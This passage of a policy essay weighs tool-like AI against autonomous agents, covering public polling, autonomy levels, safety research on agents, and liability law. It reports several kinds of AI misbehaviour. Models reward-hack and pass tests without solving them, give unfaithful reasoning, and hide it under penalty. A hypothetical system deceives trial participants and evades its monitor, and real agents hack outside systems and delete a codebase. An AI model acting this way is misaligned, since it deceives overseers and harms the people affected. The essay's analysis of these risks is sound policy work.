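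According to its website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed the Declaration. The signatories include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, who rarely support the same political causes, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The organisations include an actors' union, a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

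The Declaration says people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and should be able to understand, guide and override it. It would require powerful systems to have an off switch, and would prohibit developers from designing AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems that aren't obviously controllable would need independent review before development. The Declaration also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

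None of this rules out agents. A customer who asks Booked AI's agent to buy a flight has chosen to delegate the purchase and can refuse to approve the payment. This may help explain how an executive at a company that sells agents could sign. Some supporters also had reservations. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorsed the spirit of the principles and added its own demands for workers, while the Project Liberty Institute wrote that some of the liability provisions needed more detail. The signatures are good evidence that people with very different politics dislike the direction of AI development, but weaker evidence that they agree on how much autonomy an agent should have.

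### What voters told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, the Declaration's sponsor, also commissioned an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February and reported in its *New Poll* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, then said how far they agreed with particular principles.

In the main pair of options, 80% chose a future in which AI serves people and humans stay in charge, while 10% chose fast progress with light regulation. Most of Kamala Harris's voters (89%) and Trump's (73%) chose the first option. On control, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate, while 11% preferred to give it more independence to gain speed and scale. On shutdown, 83% agreed that operators must be able to turn powerful systems off promptly.

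The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, far too small to explain a 70-point gap. The wording is a bigger problem. The winning statement in the main pair also included promises to protect children, strengthen privacy, prevent concentrations of power and hold companies accountable. A parent who worried about chatbots but had no opinion on agents had good reason to choose it. The alternative combined fast progress with avoiding heavy rules and letting markets decide, so anyone who wanted fast progress under strict regulation had no good option.

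Respondents also did not have to say whether they would accept the drawbacks of human control, such as paying more for a product that stops to ask permission, or slower medical research. A sponsor that campaigns for one side has little reason to ask such questions, although the answers would reveal more about how strong the preference is. The statement on control has another weakness as evidence that people prefer tools, because someone who lets an agent run with full automatic approval has also decided what to delegate and could sincerely choose the same answer.

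### Why people could prefer tools and still get agents

Even if most people would prefer a world where AI stays a tool, they might still end up with agents, because each buyer decides only which product to buy.

Suppose that switching from a tool to an agent saves a firm $10,000 a year, but the agent's mistakes cost the firm $1,000 on average and cost other firms a total of $15,000. The firm gains $9,000 by switching, whatever the others do. But once every firm has switched, each also loses about $15,000 to the others' agents, which leaves it $6,000 worse off than if they had all kept their tools. Every owner could therefore truthfully say in a survey that tools were better and still buy an agent.

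Let *b* be the buyer's saving from switching to an agent, *c* the harm to the buyer and *e* the harm to everyone else. The buyer switches if *b* is greater than *c*, but society gains only if *b* is greater than *c* + *e*. Markets therefore produce too many agents when *b* is between *c* and *c* + *e*. The harm to the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into counts toward *e*, because those companies were not running the test.

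The private gain from using an agent can be large. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an experienced programmer who had stopped coding in early 2023 describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to build a personal system connected to email, messaging, calendars and other services. Most of the connections took a weekend. The programmer no longer needs to edit or even look at the code, and had trouble finding time to write about agents because using them was so absorbing. People who enjoy a product that much will not give it up because it slightly increases a risk that everyone shares.

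The same reasoning limits the case for tools. If the harm to others in the example were $5,000 instead of $15,000, society would gain $4,000 from each firm's switch, and a rule against agents would make people poorer. So people who favour tools need to show that agents' harms outweigh their benefits. Data on insurance claims and accidents might eventually settle this for everyday errors. For a catastrophe that has never happened, *e* depends on a disputed probability, and a small change in the estimate can reverse the conclusion.

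### How law closes such gaps elsewhere

Those who think the outcome is open reply that other industries have the same problem and that governments often solve it. A driver in the early 1970s had little reason to pay for a catalytic converter, because almost all of the benefit of cleaner air went to other people. US emission limits then led carmakers to fit converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year, so most buyers got one whether or not they would have chosen to pay for it.

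Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complains that sandwich makers face more regulation than AI companies. The Declaration asks companies to test chatbots for harm to users' mental health before release, as they would test a drug.

Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI*, published in May 2026, applies this thinking to autonomy. The 2025 essay mostly explained what governments should prevent, while the new series pays more attention to how tools could win in the market. According to its launch text, which a signatory reprinted in Donline's *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (2026), the series addresses questions that the Declaration left open, including what human control requires technically and who should be liable for harm. Aguirre would hold developers more responsible the more autonomous their systems are, and would require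 stronger assurance as capability and risk increase. He would also control access to computing power to prevent superintelligence, while leaving room for Tool AI that can compete commercially.

In the series, Aguirre also treats reducing autonomy as only part of making AI serve its users. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* describes companies racing to capture people's attention and emotional attachment, as well as to automate work and build superintelligence. A companion chatbot that only talks may have very little autonomy, but Aguirre would not count it as a good tool if the company designed it to make people dependent.

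It is less certain that governments will pass such laws than that the laws could work. *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter, describes two events from May 2026. The White House reportedly dropped an order for pre-release federal safety evaluations of leading AI systems after a call from the venture capitalist David Sacks, although 82% of Americans in a recent poll supported such reviews. The same month, the Illinois House passed a bill requiring independent annual audits of major AI developers' safety disclosures, despite lobbying by large technology companies. The bill became law in July. Evidently, neither public support nor organised opposition always decides the outcome, so campaigners' money might change it in situations like these.

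The comparison with other industries also suggests that such laws more often make a profitable product safer than remove it from the market. Emission limits made cars cleaner without ending their use, and required drug trials have not stopped patients from taking medicine. Governments have phased out some products almost entirely, such as the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers had substitutes that did nearly the same job. Drexler's argument therefore matters to the politics as well as the technology. Strict limits on agents could be realistic if services can replace agents with little loss. Otherwise, lawmakers are more likely to accept agents and regulate how companies build them.

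## The view that influence lies in how agents are built

Some people in the safety community take a position between these two views. They expect agents to spread regardless of what funders do, but think that funders and researchers can still affect how much agents do on their own and how easily people can follow what they are doing and stop them. On this view, funders should worry less about the number of agents and more about their design.

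However, well-designed agents are also easier to sell, so work that makes agents safer may make them more common. Critics have accused safety researchers of having this effect before.

### One research agent with five kinds of user

Feng and colleagues give five versions of one example, one for each of their user roles, in which a research agent gets a request about generative AI and the US economy. In every version, the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer.

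A user who acts as an operator runs the project and decides, for example, to read reports before looking at data. The agent helps with searches and summaries and offers to complete lines of code for a chart. It may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves that to the user.

A user who acts as a collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly, perhaps keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over.

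A user acting as a consultant can advise the agent but may be unable to take over. The user comments on the plan, and the agent rewrites it and then asks which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can also pause the agent and request changes.

An approver sees the plan only for information. The agent chooses the datasets itself and ignores articles it can't open, unless they need a password the user might supply. Before writing the report, it proposes a bulleted document and waits for a yes or no, though it could have asked a consultant what the report should contain.

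An observer can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene. The agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of this arrangement outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that people would only introduce errors.

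The example can't show which of the five versions developers will choose, and recently they have been choosing more autonomy. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that agents' autonomy rose during 2025 as companies released them faster. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) nonetheless expects most real applications to stay within the lowest three of its own five levels, which rate agents by what an organisation authorises them to do.

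The user's role also leaves out whether an agent's action can be undone, which, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* points out, does not depend on who approved it. A coding agent's change to a stored program is usually easy to reverse, while a command to an industrial chemical process may not be. Developers could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, which would take users much less time than approving everything.

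Approval can also mean little in practice. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent with harmful aims could gain more freedom by exploiting users who approve without reading. They compare an agent that earns money on its own with one that needs a single click from its user before it can act. A company's safety rules might treat the fully independent agent as more dangerous, but the risks are similar.

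They propose autonomy certificates so that others can rely on a developer's choice. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new setting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) already uses the five levels to classify agents on the market, and also records which actions need approval and whether users can withdraw that approval.

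In the test that Feng and colleagues suggest, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers then add human involvement one level at a time until it does well enough. The test does not show whether the agent needs help because its designers made it wait for permission or because it is bad at the job. A regulator would want to know the reason, since a better model would do the job well but would still have to wait for permission.

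### Christiano's case for agents with readable steps

Developers also choose how an agent reaches its decisions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the research organisation that METR grew out of, argued that agents built from language models could be an unusually safe way to make powerful AI. He wanted evaluators to publish more about what such agents could do, and responded to the objection that this would speed up the agents' development.

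Christiano had in mind programs such as AutoGPT, which prompts a language model for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step and then repeats the process. Each step is a task that people can understand, and the parts of the system communicate in ordinary language. He worried about the alternative, a single large model that developers train from end to end, rewarding it for final results without knowing how it gets them.

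He thought agents with readable steps were safer partly because the model picks steps that a person would rate highly, so developers don't have to define success as a measurable score, which a system could learn to raise by cheating. Dividing up a task also lets developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive the people training them. People can also inspect and change the intermediate steps.

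Christiano therefore preferred that AI reach a given level of ability by relying more on agents than on larger models. He tentatively guessed that better agent designs did more good than harm. But he hesitated to recommend speeding up agent development for the sake of safety, and strongly discouraged others from trying, because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements. His argument gives safety researchers a reason to worry less about accidentally advancing agents, but it gives funders little reason to pay for faster agent development.

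### How training has changed since 2023

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that AutoGPT didn't work and that splitting up tasks rarely improved results. He expected companies to train agents end to end, by reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and thought this would be among the worst ways to build AI that people could check or align. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference and offered to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools.

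Each was partly right. Today's agents do rely on written reasoning and tools. But developers have also relied on reinforcement learning, which has brought the cheating that Christiano hoped readable agents would avoid. He had thought agents might become as useful as people before "reward hacking" became serious. Reward hacking is when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. By 2026, it was a leading concern among people who design AI evaluations, according to Casper and Mindermann. In one case, a model wrote "let's hack" and then passed programming tests without solving the problems.

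Researchers could easily recognise that cheating because the model had written down what it was doing. Written reasoning isn't always so accurate. Models have claimed to reach an answer by logic when they had used a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being B. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model may also learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour.

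People also disagree about how much a model can work out without writing anything down. One person who replied to Habryka cited experiments in which models did badly at combining several facts unless they wrote out the steps. Habryka answered that models get most hard questions right even when they must give the answer first, so they need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems. But planning a complicated deception might be one of those problems, and monitoring could then catch it.

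Christiano's premise therefore still holds in part, and whether it continues to hold depends on developers' future decisions. For example, they could avoid training methods that reward a model for hiding its reasoning, even if those methods would make it slightly more capable. Safety researchers can influence such decisions by measuring what companies lose when reasoning becomes unreadable, though competition may still lead companies to abandon their own rules.

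### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano had also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that his critics blame for speeding up AI. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on this at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he thought teaching AI to do what people want was a first step towards aligning more powerful systems.

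OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. In a defence of the research published in early 2023, Christiano argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the simple solution and seen where it failed. He added that they needed practice in turning theories into working systems.

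He thought the commercial effect was small, because companies could have made chatbots useful by training them to imitate good conversations, and somebody would have developed training with human feedback anyway once it was worth enough money. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Habryka thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited human feedback with at least half of this. He also complained that people defended the research by saying both that it made an important difference and that others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that doing the research early let researchers start sooner on the next problem, but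 he conceded that most of the follow-up work had needed larger models than he expected, so they could have waited.

The two came closer to agreement once they compared figures. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano then estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward human-level AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. These were guesses by well-informed people about the effect of the whole product, and human feedback was one part of it.

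A rough test came a few weeks later, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile to some users. Outside observers suspected that Microsoft had not trained it with human feedback. Habryka took this as evidence that a company couldn't sell a good chatbot without such training. Others answered that the Bing chatbot also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without human feedback did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Nobody could tell which explanation was right, because there was only one product and Microsoft had not disclosed how it was trained.

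The same charge applies more strongly to agents, because unreliability is one of the main things holding them back. Casper and Mindermann describe reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adoption, and conclude that progress on them is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They mean to encourage companies and governments to fund the research, but a funder who would prefer fewer agents has reason to be wary, since the research could speed their adoption.

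Suppose an agent causes one serious accident in every 1,000 jobs and companies give it 100,000 jobs a year, so it causes 100 accidents a year. If safety researchers halve the accident rate and companies respond by giving the agent 300,000 jobs a year, it will cause 150. The extra jobs may well be worth the extra accidents, but someone who looked only at the accident rate would think that accidents had halved.

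Christiano's point about replacement also applies here. Companies have strong reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers, so outside money for general reliability may only speed up improvement slightly. They have less reason to look for faults that customers never notice, such as an agent behaving well only when it detects a test. Research on these faults is less likely to boost sales or to happen without outside support, so funders who take the criticism seriously should favour it.

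### Whether delay makes agents arrive more abruptly

If safety work can accidentally speed up the development of agents, a funder might want to slow that development deliberately. Christiano's 2023 argument about sharing information gives a reason for caution. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. He compared the unused potential to dry tinder, because if agents turned out to be valuable, investment would rush in and quickly find the easy improvements that earlier researchers had missed.

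Christiano guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, later progress would slow by about half a day, because fewer easy improvements would remain. Society would lose a day of preparation now and get back half a day later, when AI was more powerful and each day of safety research was worth more. If later progress slows by *r* days and a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net gain, measured in present days, is *rv* − 1. With *r* at 0.5, improving agents sooner helps only if *v* is greater than 2.

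He thought a later day would be about twice as valuable for technical research, which makes the result neutral, and even more valuable for policy. But he considered any value of *r* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. If *v* is 2, the result ranges from losing a day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 of a day, so the calculation doesn't determine whether delay is good or bad.

Others in the safety community use a related argument to reach the bolder conclusion that researchers should develop agents sooner and slow down work on language models that only answer questions, which is the opposite of what Aguirre recommends. These models are getting better at planning and forecasting, and the first agents that really pursue goals of their own could use them as advisers. That could make the agents far more dangerous on arrival than if they had come earlier and had to plan for themselves. A model that plans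 as well as a person would help people less than it would help these agents, because people can already plan that well.

The argument was more convincing before agents were in wide use. Developers now build planning ability and agents from the same models, so new agents can use better planning as soon as it exists. Christiano thought that areas with high investment gave back less time than neglected ones, and agents are no longer neglected. By his reasoning, *r* has probably fallen since 2023, which weakens the case against slowing agents down.

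The risk of abruptness still applies where rules keep agents out of a particular activity. Suppose a country bans agents from managing its power grid for ten years and then lifts the ban overnight. Operators would hand the grid to agents that had improved for ten years, without any experience of how agents fail at that job. The country could avoid much of this danger by allowing trials during the ban and relaxing it in stages. The risk of abruptness is a better argument against ending limits suddenly than against having them.

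### What the Singapore Consensus recommends for agents

Researchers who disagree about whether to build more powerful agents can still agree on how to make them safer. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May 2026. The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, present it as a set of priorities for technical research and leave policy aside.

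For agents, the priorities include confining them to environments where mistakes can't spread, making test results better predictors of performance in real jobs, and protecting agents from instructions that attackers hide in web pages or documents. Researchers also need ways to monitor agents while they run and to trace actions to a particular agent. They need to test groups of agents together as well, because agents that are safe alone may fail when they interact.

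A companion report sets out ten principles for companies that build or use agents. The table gives the five that most directly affect how much control people keep, applied to the research agent from Feng and colleagues' example.

| Principle | What it would mean for the research agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read websites and edit one document, and needs new permission for anything else |
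| Auditability | It leaves a record of its searches and calculations that nobody can secretly alter |
| Interruptibility | The user can pause or stop it through a control that the agent can't reach |
| Legibility | It explains why it chose a dataset, in terms the user can follow |
| Human oversight | It asks before doing anything costly or irreversible, such as buying data |

The other five principles cover the identity of agents, testing before release, resistance to attack, the stability of groups of agents, and checks that an agent's behaviour doesn't drift.

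On interruptibility, the companion report describes systems that respond to a problem in stages, first slowing the agent, then cutting off its access to sensitive material, and shutting it down only if necessary. It also calls for ways to reverse what an agent has done, since stopping an agent doesn't restore the files it deleted. According to the main report, an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

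Some of the principles have more evidence behind them than others. Tools for limiting an agent's permissions already exist, and several large companies use them, while methods for keeping groups of agents stable are still at the research stage. The companion report mostly collects what developers and governments recommend or say they do. It is useful for finding common practices but doesn't measure how many accidents each one prevents.

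The Consensus also points out that many recent incidents could have been prevented with existing methods that companies hadn't adopted. It concludes that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them, which is awkward for funders who mainly support technical research. If this is right, some of the best opportunities to improve how developers build agents lie in law and company policy, even for people who don't want to reduce the number of agents.

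### Whether safer agents are a third outcome

A world of safe agents might be a third possible future, alongside the services world and the agentic world. Christiano's readable agents give this idea some support. They act in the world, so they are agents by Karnofsky's test, but their parts do small tasks with clear limits, much like Drexler's services. An AI system built this way could be as useful as an ordinary agent while giving people many more places to step in.

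Most of the proposals in the Singapore Consensus would make a world of agents less dangerous without leaving more decisions to people. For example, an agent with a traceable identity and strong protection against attackers may still run a business without asking anyone. A rule that an agent must consult its user before every major choice does leave more decisions to people, and if enough powerful systems worked that way, the world would be closer to the services end of the scale.

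Whether a safer design lasts also matters. A developer can turn a consultant into an observer with a software update, and users of coding agents already tend to grant more freedom as they gain experience. If the design can disappear that easily, a funder should treat it as a temporary feature of the agentic world. It would look more like a separate outcome if something made it last, such as a law, an insurer's conditions or a technical advantage that competitors also wanted.

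For planning purposes, a world with safer agents is usually a better version of the agentic world. Funders who counted it as a third outcome could credit the same project twice, once for making agents less harmful and again for making a safe future more likely. They can avoid this by asking separately whether a project reduces the harm agents do and whether it changes how many decisions people still make themselves. Some projects, such as research on approval screens that people will read, may do both.

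## Whether liability rules push developers towards less autonomous AI

If liability law makes a company pay for the harm its agents do to outsiders, the company may sell a less autonomous product or keep the autonomy and add better safeguards. The choice depends largely on whether it must pay for all the harm its agents cause or only for harm that results from the company's own carelessness.

### Why careful drivers still drive too much

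Most accident claims in the United States and Europe depend on negligence, so people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared how the two rules affect behaviour.

Negligence rules affect how carefully people do something risky, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do. Even careful drivers occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for such accidents, so they may drive on a whim even though every extra mile adds a little risk for other people. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they drive only when the trip is worth the risk. Similarly, taxi firms that had to pay for all their accidents would raise fares by the expected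 cost, and people would take fewer taxis.

Courts could close this gap by treating too much driving as negligence. Shavell thought they rarely did so because they have no good way to decide how many miles a person should drive. The same problem affects anything else that courts leave out when they judge reasonable care, such as how much a firm spends on safety research.

A court might find that a developer took reasonable care in testing, securing and monitoring an agent, and never consider whether the agent should have been acting alone.

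### One agent under different liability rules

Consider a developer that can sell an office agent in two versions. One works alone, and the other asks for approval before doing anything consequential. Customers save time with the autonomous version, so it earns the developer $10 more per customer. It also causes expected harm of $12 per customer to outsiders, compared with $1 for the version that needs approval. With either version, the developer has taken every precaution a court would expect.

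The table shows what the developer earns per customer after paying for harm, relative to selling the approval version with no liability.

| Liability rule | Autonomous version | Version needing approval | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with a careful developer | $10 | $0 | Autonomy |
| Strict liability, victims recover everything | −$2 | −$1 | Approval |
| Strict liability, victims recover half | $4 | −$0.50 | Autonomy |

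Autonomy leaves society $1 worse off per customer, since the extra harm of $11 exceeds the extra profit of $10. Under a negligence rule, the developer can ignore that harm. Strict liability makes the approval version more profitable, but only if victims can recover nearly all their losses. If they recover half, autonomy adds $5.50 to the developer's costs, and the autonomous version is again more profitable.

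More generally, if autonomy earns an extra *g* and causes extra harm *d*, and victims recover a share *r* of their losses, the developer prefers autonomy whenever *g* is greater than *rd*. In this example, victims would have to recover more than 10/11 of the harm, or about 91%, to change the decision. That is unlikely when many victims won't know whose agent harmed them or won't find it worth suing. If autonomy earned only an extra $3, recovering 28% would be enough. Strict liability is therefore less likely to reduce autonomy in products where customers value it more.

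The result for negligence assumes that the court overlooks the approval step. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Approval costs $10 and prevents $11 of harm, so a court that had these figures and thought of approval as a precaution would find it careless to leave approval out, as the autonomous version does.

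A real court could hardly detect a difference as small as 10 versus 11, but it might recognise a clearer case, such as an agent that can delete a company's backups without asking. Safety researchers could therefore make negligence law more effective by measuring how much harm approval steps prevent and what those steps cost.

Liability matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk. Shavell showed that such customers treat expected harm as part of the price and buy the right amount even under a negligence rule. People who aren't customers can't protect themselves by choosing a different product, but they can sometimes take other precautions, such as securing their websites. A rule that always compensated them would weaken their incentive to do so.

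Shavell proved that no liability rule based on losses and care gives both the injurer and the victim ideal incentives, because each would have to bear the full loss. Strict liability does better than negligence when limiting the injurer's activity is more important than limiting the victim's. This helps explain why the law already applies strict liability to owners of wild animals, whose victims are usually just going about their lives.

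### Aguirre's liability scheme

Strict liability for all AI would also raise the price of services such as translation. Aguirre proposes applying it only to the systems he considers most dangerous, in *Compute accounting technical details*, in the appendices to *Keep The Future Human*. Building or running AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that already includes blasting with explosives.

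Developers and operators of these systems would face strict, joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies, which must then divide the bill among themselves. If a start-up ran an agent on a large company's model and went bankrupt after an accident, the large company might have to pay everything. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

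A developer could return to ordinary negligence by qualifying for a safe harbour. Aguirre proposes safe harbours for three kinds of limited AI:

- Weak AI performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- Narrow AI has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- Passive AI has very little ability to act, or to do complex multi-step tasks, without direct human involvement.

Systems could also qualify if they use relatively little computing power or have a guarantee of safety. In most cases the developer would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the conditions, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

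These safe harbours would increase the reward for lower autonomy. In the worked example, a careful developer whose approval version qualified would pay nothing for that version's accidents, but would still owe $12 for the autonomous one. Victims would then have to recover about 83% of their losses, instead of 91%, for the developer to choose the approval version.

However, adding an approval screen might not be enough to make a system count as passive. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would still have very little ability to act after modest modification, and customers can often switch approval off. The general models behind today's coding agents would probably fail this test no matter how a developer packaged them. The scheme therefore gives developers a stronger reason to build narrow or non-agentic AI than to add approval steps, although under strict liability those steps would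 still save them money by preventing accidents.

Lawmakers would probably have to pass the scheme, because courts are unlikely to adopt it on their own. As Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both uncommon and dangerous. Agents are already widely used, so a company could argue that running one is a common activity. Shavell considers the restriction a mistake. It would be particularly unhelpful for agents, because the total harm they can do grows as they become more common.

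### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, or even stop the courts from functioning. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

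Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of compensation.

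A developer who expected such awards would have a reason to keep people in charge of dangerous steps, even if this did nothing to prevent small accidents. If human approval cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, the punitive damages would fall by $1 billion.

The calculation works only if the risk is always revealed by a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If that happened with one in four such deployments, the developer would expect to pay $500 million for creating a $2 billion risk, unless courts made each award four times larger. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely. This could be a serious weakness with an agent that behaves well until it can do great harm.

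US law is another obstacle. Plaintiffs normally have to prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but they couldn't overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

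A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.02%, the award would be ten times too large. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates, and have to make them before a failure has revealed how risky the system is. He has encouraged technical safety researchers to develop better ways to estimate these risks. Funders could pay for that research now, and it would help regulators and insurers even if courts never adopted his proposal.

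### The case for negligence or regulation

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. They worry that courts adapt too slowly, that some developers will press ahead despite the threat of lawsuits, and that strict liability could hinder innovation.

The worry about innovation is partly justified because developers capture only part of the benefit of what they build. If the autonomous agent in the worked example also brought outsiders $3 of benefits per customer, society would be $2 better off with it, but strict liability would still lead the developer to drop it. Weil would keep the liability and subsidise useful AI directly. That seems right in principle, though governments would need to know which systems deserve the subsidy.

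A negligence rule has the advantage that a developer who follows good practice can expect not to pay damages. But a court has to decide what good practice is, in a field where nobody knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer that question. Weil adds that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new safety methods, while negligence only requires them to use established ones.

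Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, and they can require approval for a dangerous action without putting a price on the harm. Weil objects that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. This objection is stronger against detailed technical standards than against a simple rule that a person must approve certain actions.

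ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares ordinary liability for agents with a compromise that would give developers immunity from some lawsuits in exchange for good governance. Immunity would lead to less autonomy only if its conditions included limits on autonomy.

### What current laws and bills reward

Companies in the United States usually can't escape responsibility by blaming their software. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) reports that the leading summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. It is less clear how a developer and a user should share the blame. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays or how careful developers have to be, although senior figures around President Trump argue that existing liability law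 would work better than new rules.

The main federal hacking law may even favour more autonomous AI. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, which is difficult if no employee told the agent to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a former Justice Department official who wouldn't expect a charge under the current statute. One lawyer disagreed, arguing that after several incidents companies can no longer say they didn't know what their agents could do. If the official is right, a company is safer from prosecution when its agent decides to hack someone than when an employee decides to.

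Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk, the act would apply hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who failed to provide reasonable safeguards would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

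Liability under Hawley's bill depends on recklessness and reasonable safeguards, although his summary of his approach, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. A developer could therefore comply by isolating and monitoring a fully autonomous agent. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that books the wrong hotel. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicts that liable companies would give more attention to how they develop and train their models. They could do so without making the models less autonomous.

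A court might decide that reasonable safeguards include human approval. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that companies instead use other AI systems to monitor agents. If that is normal industry practice, a court may well accept it as reasonable.

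An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, could do more to reduce autonomy. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a test of whether the developer could have used a "reasonable alternative design". A victim's lawyer could argue that the same agent with an approval step was such a design, and the developer would have to defend leaving the step out. Safety organisations could support such cases with expert evidence, which would cost far less than a campaign for strict liability.

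Other federal proposals mostly concern developers' duty of care or access to the courts. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In the worked example, easier lawsuits would raise the share of harm that victims recover, but this would affect a careful developer only under strict liability. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

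The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability while making fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

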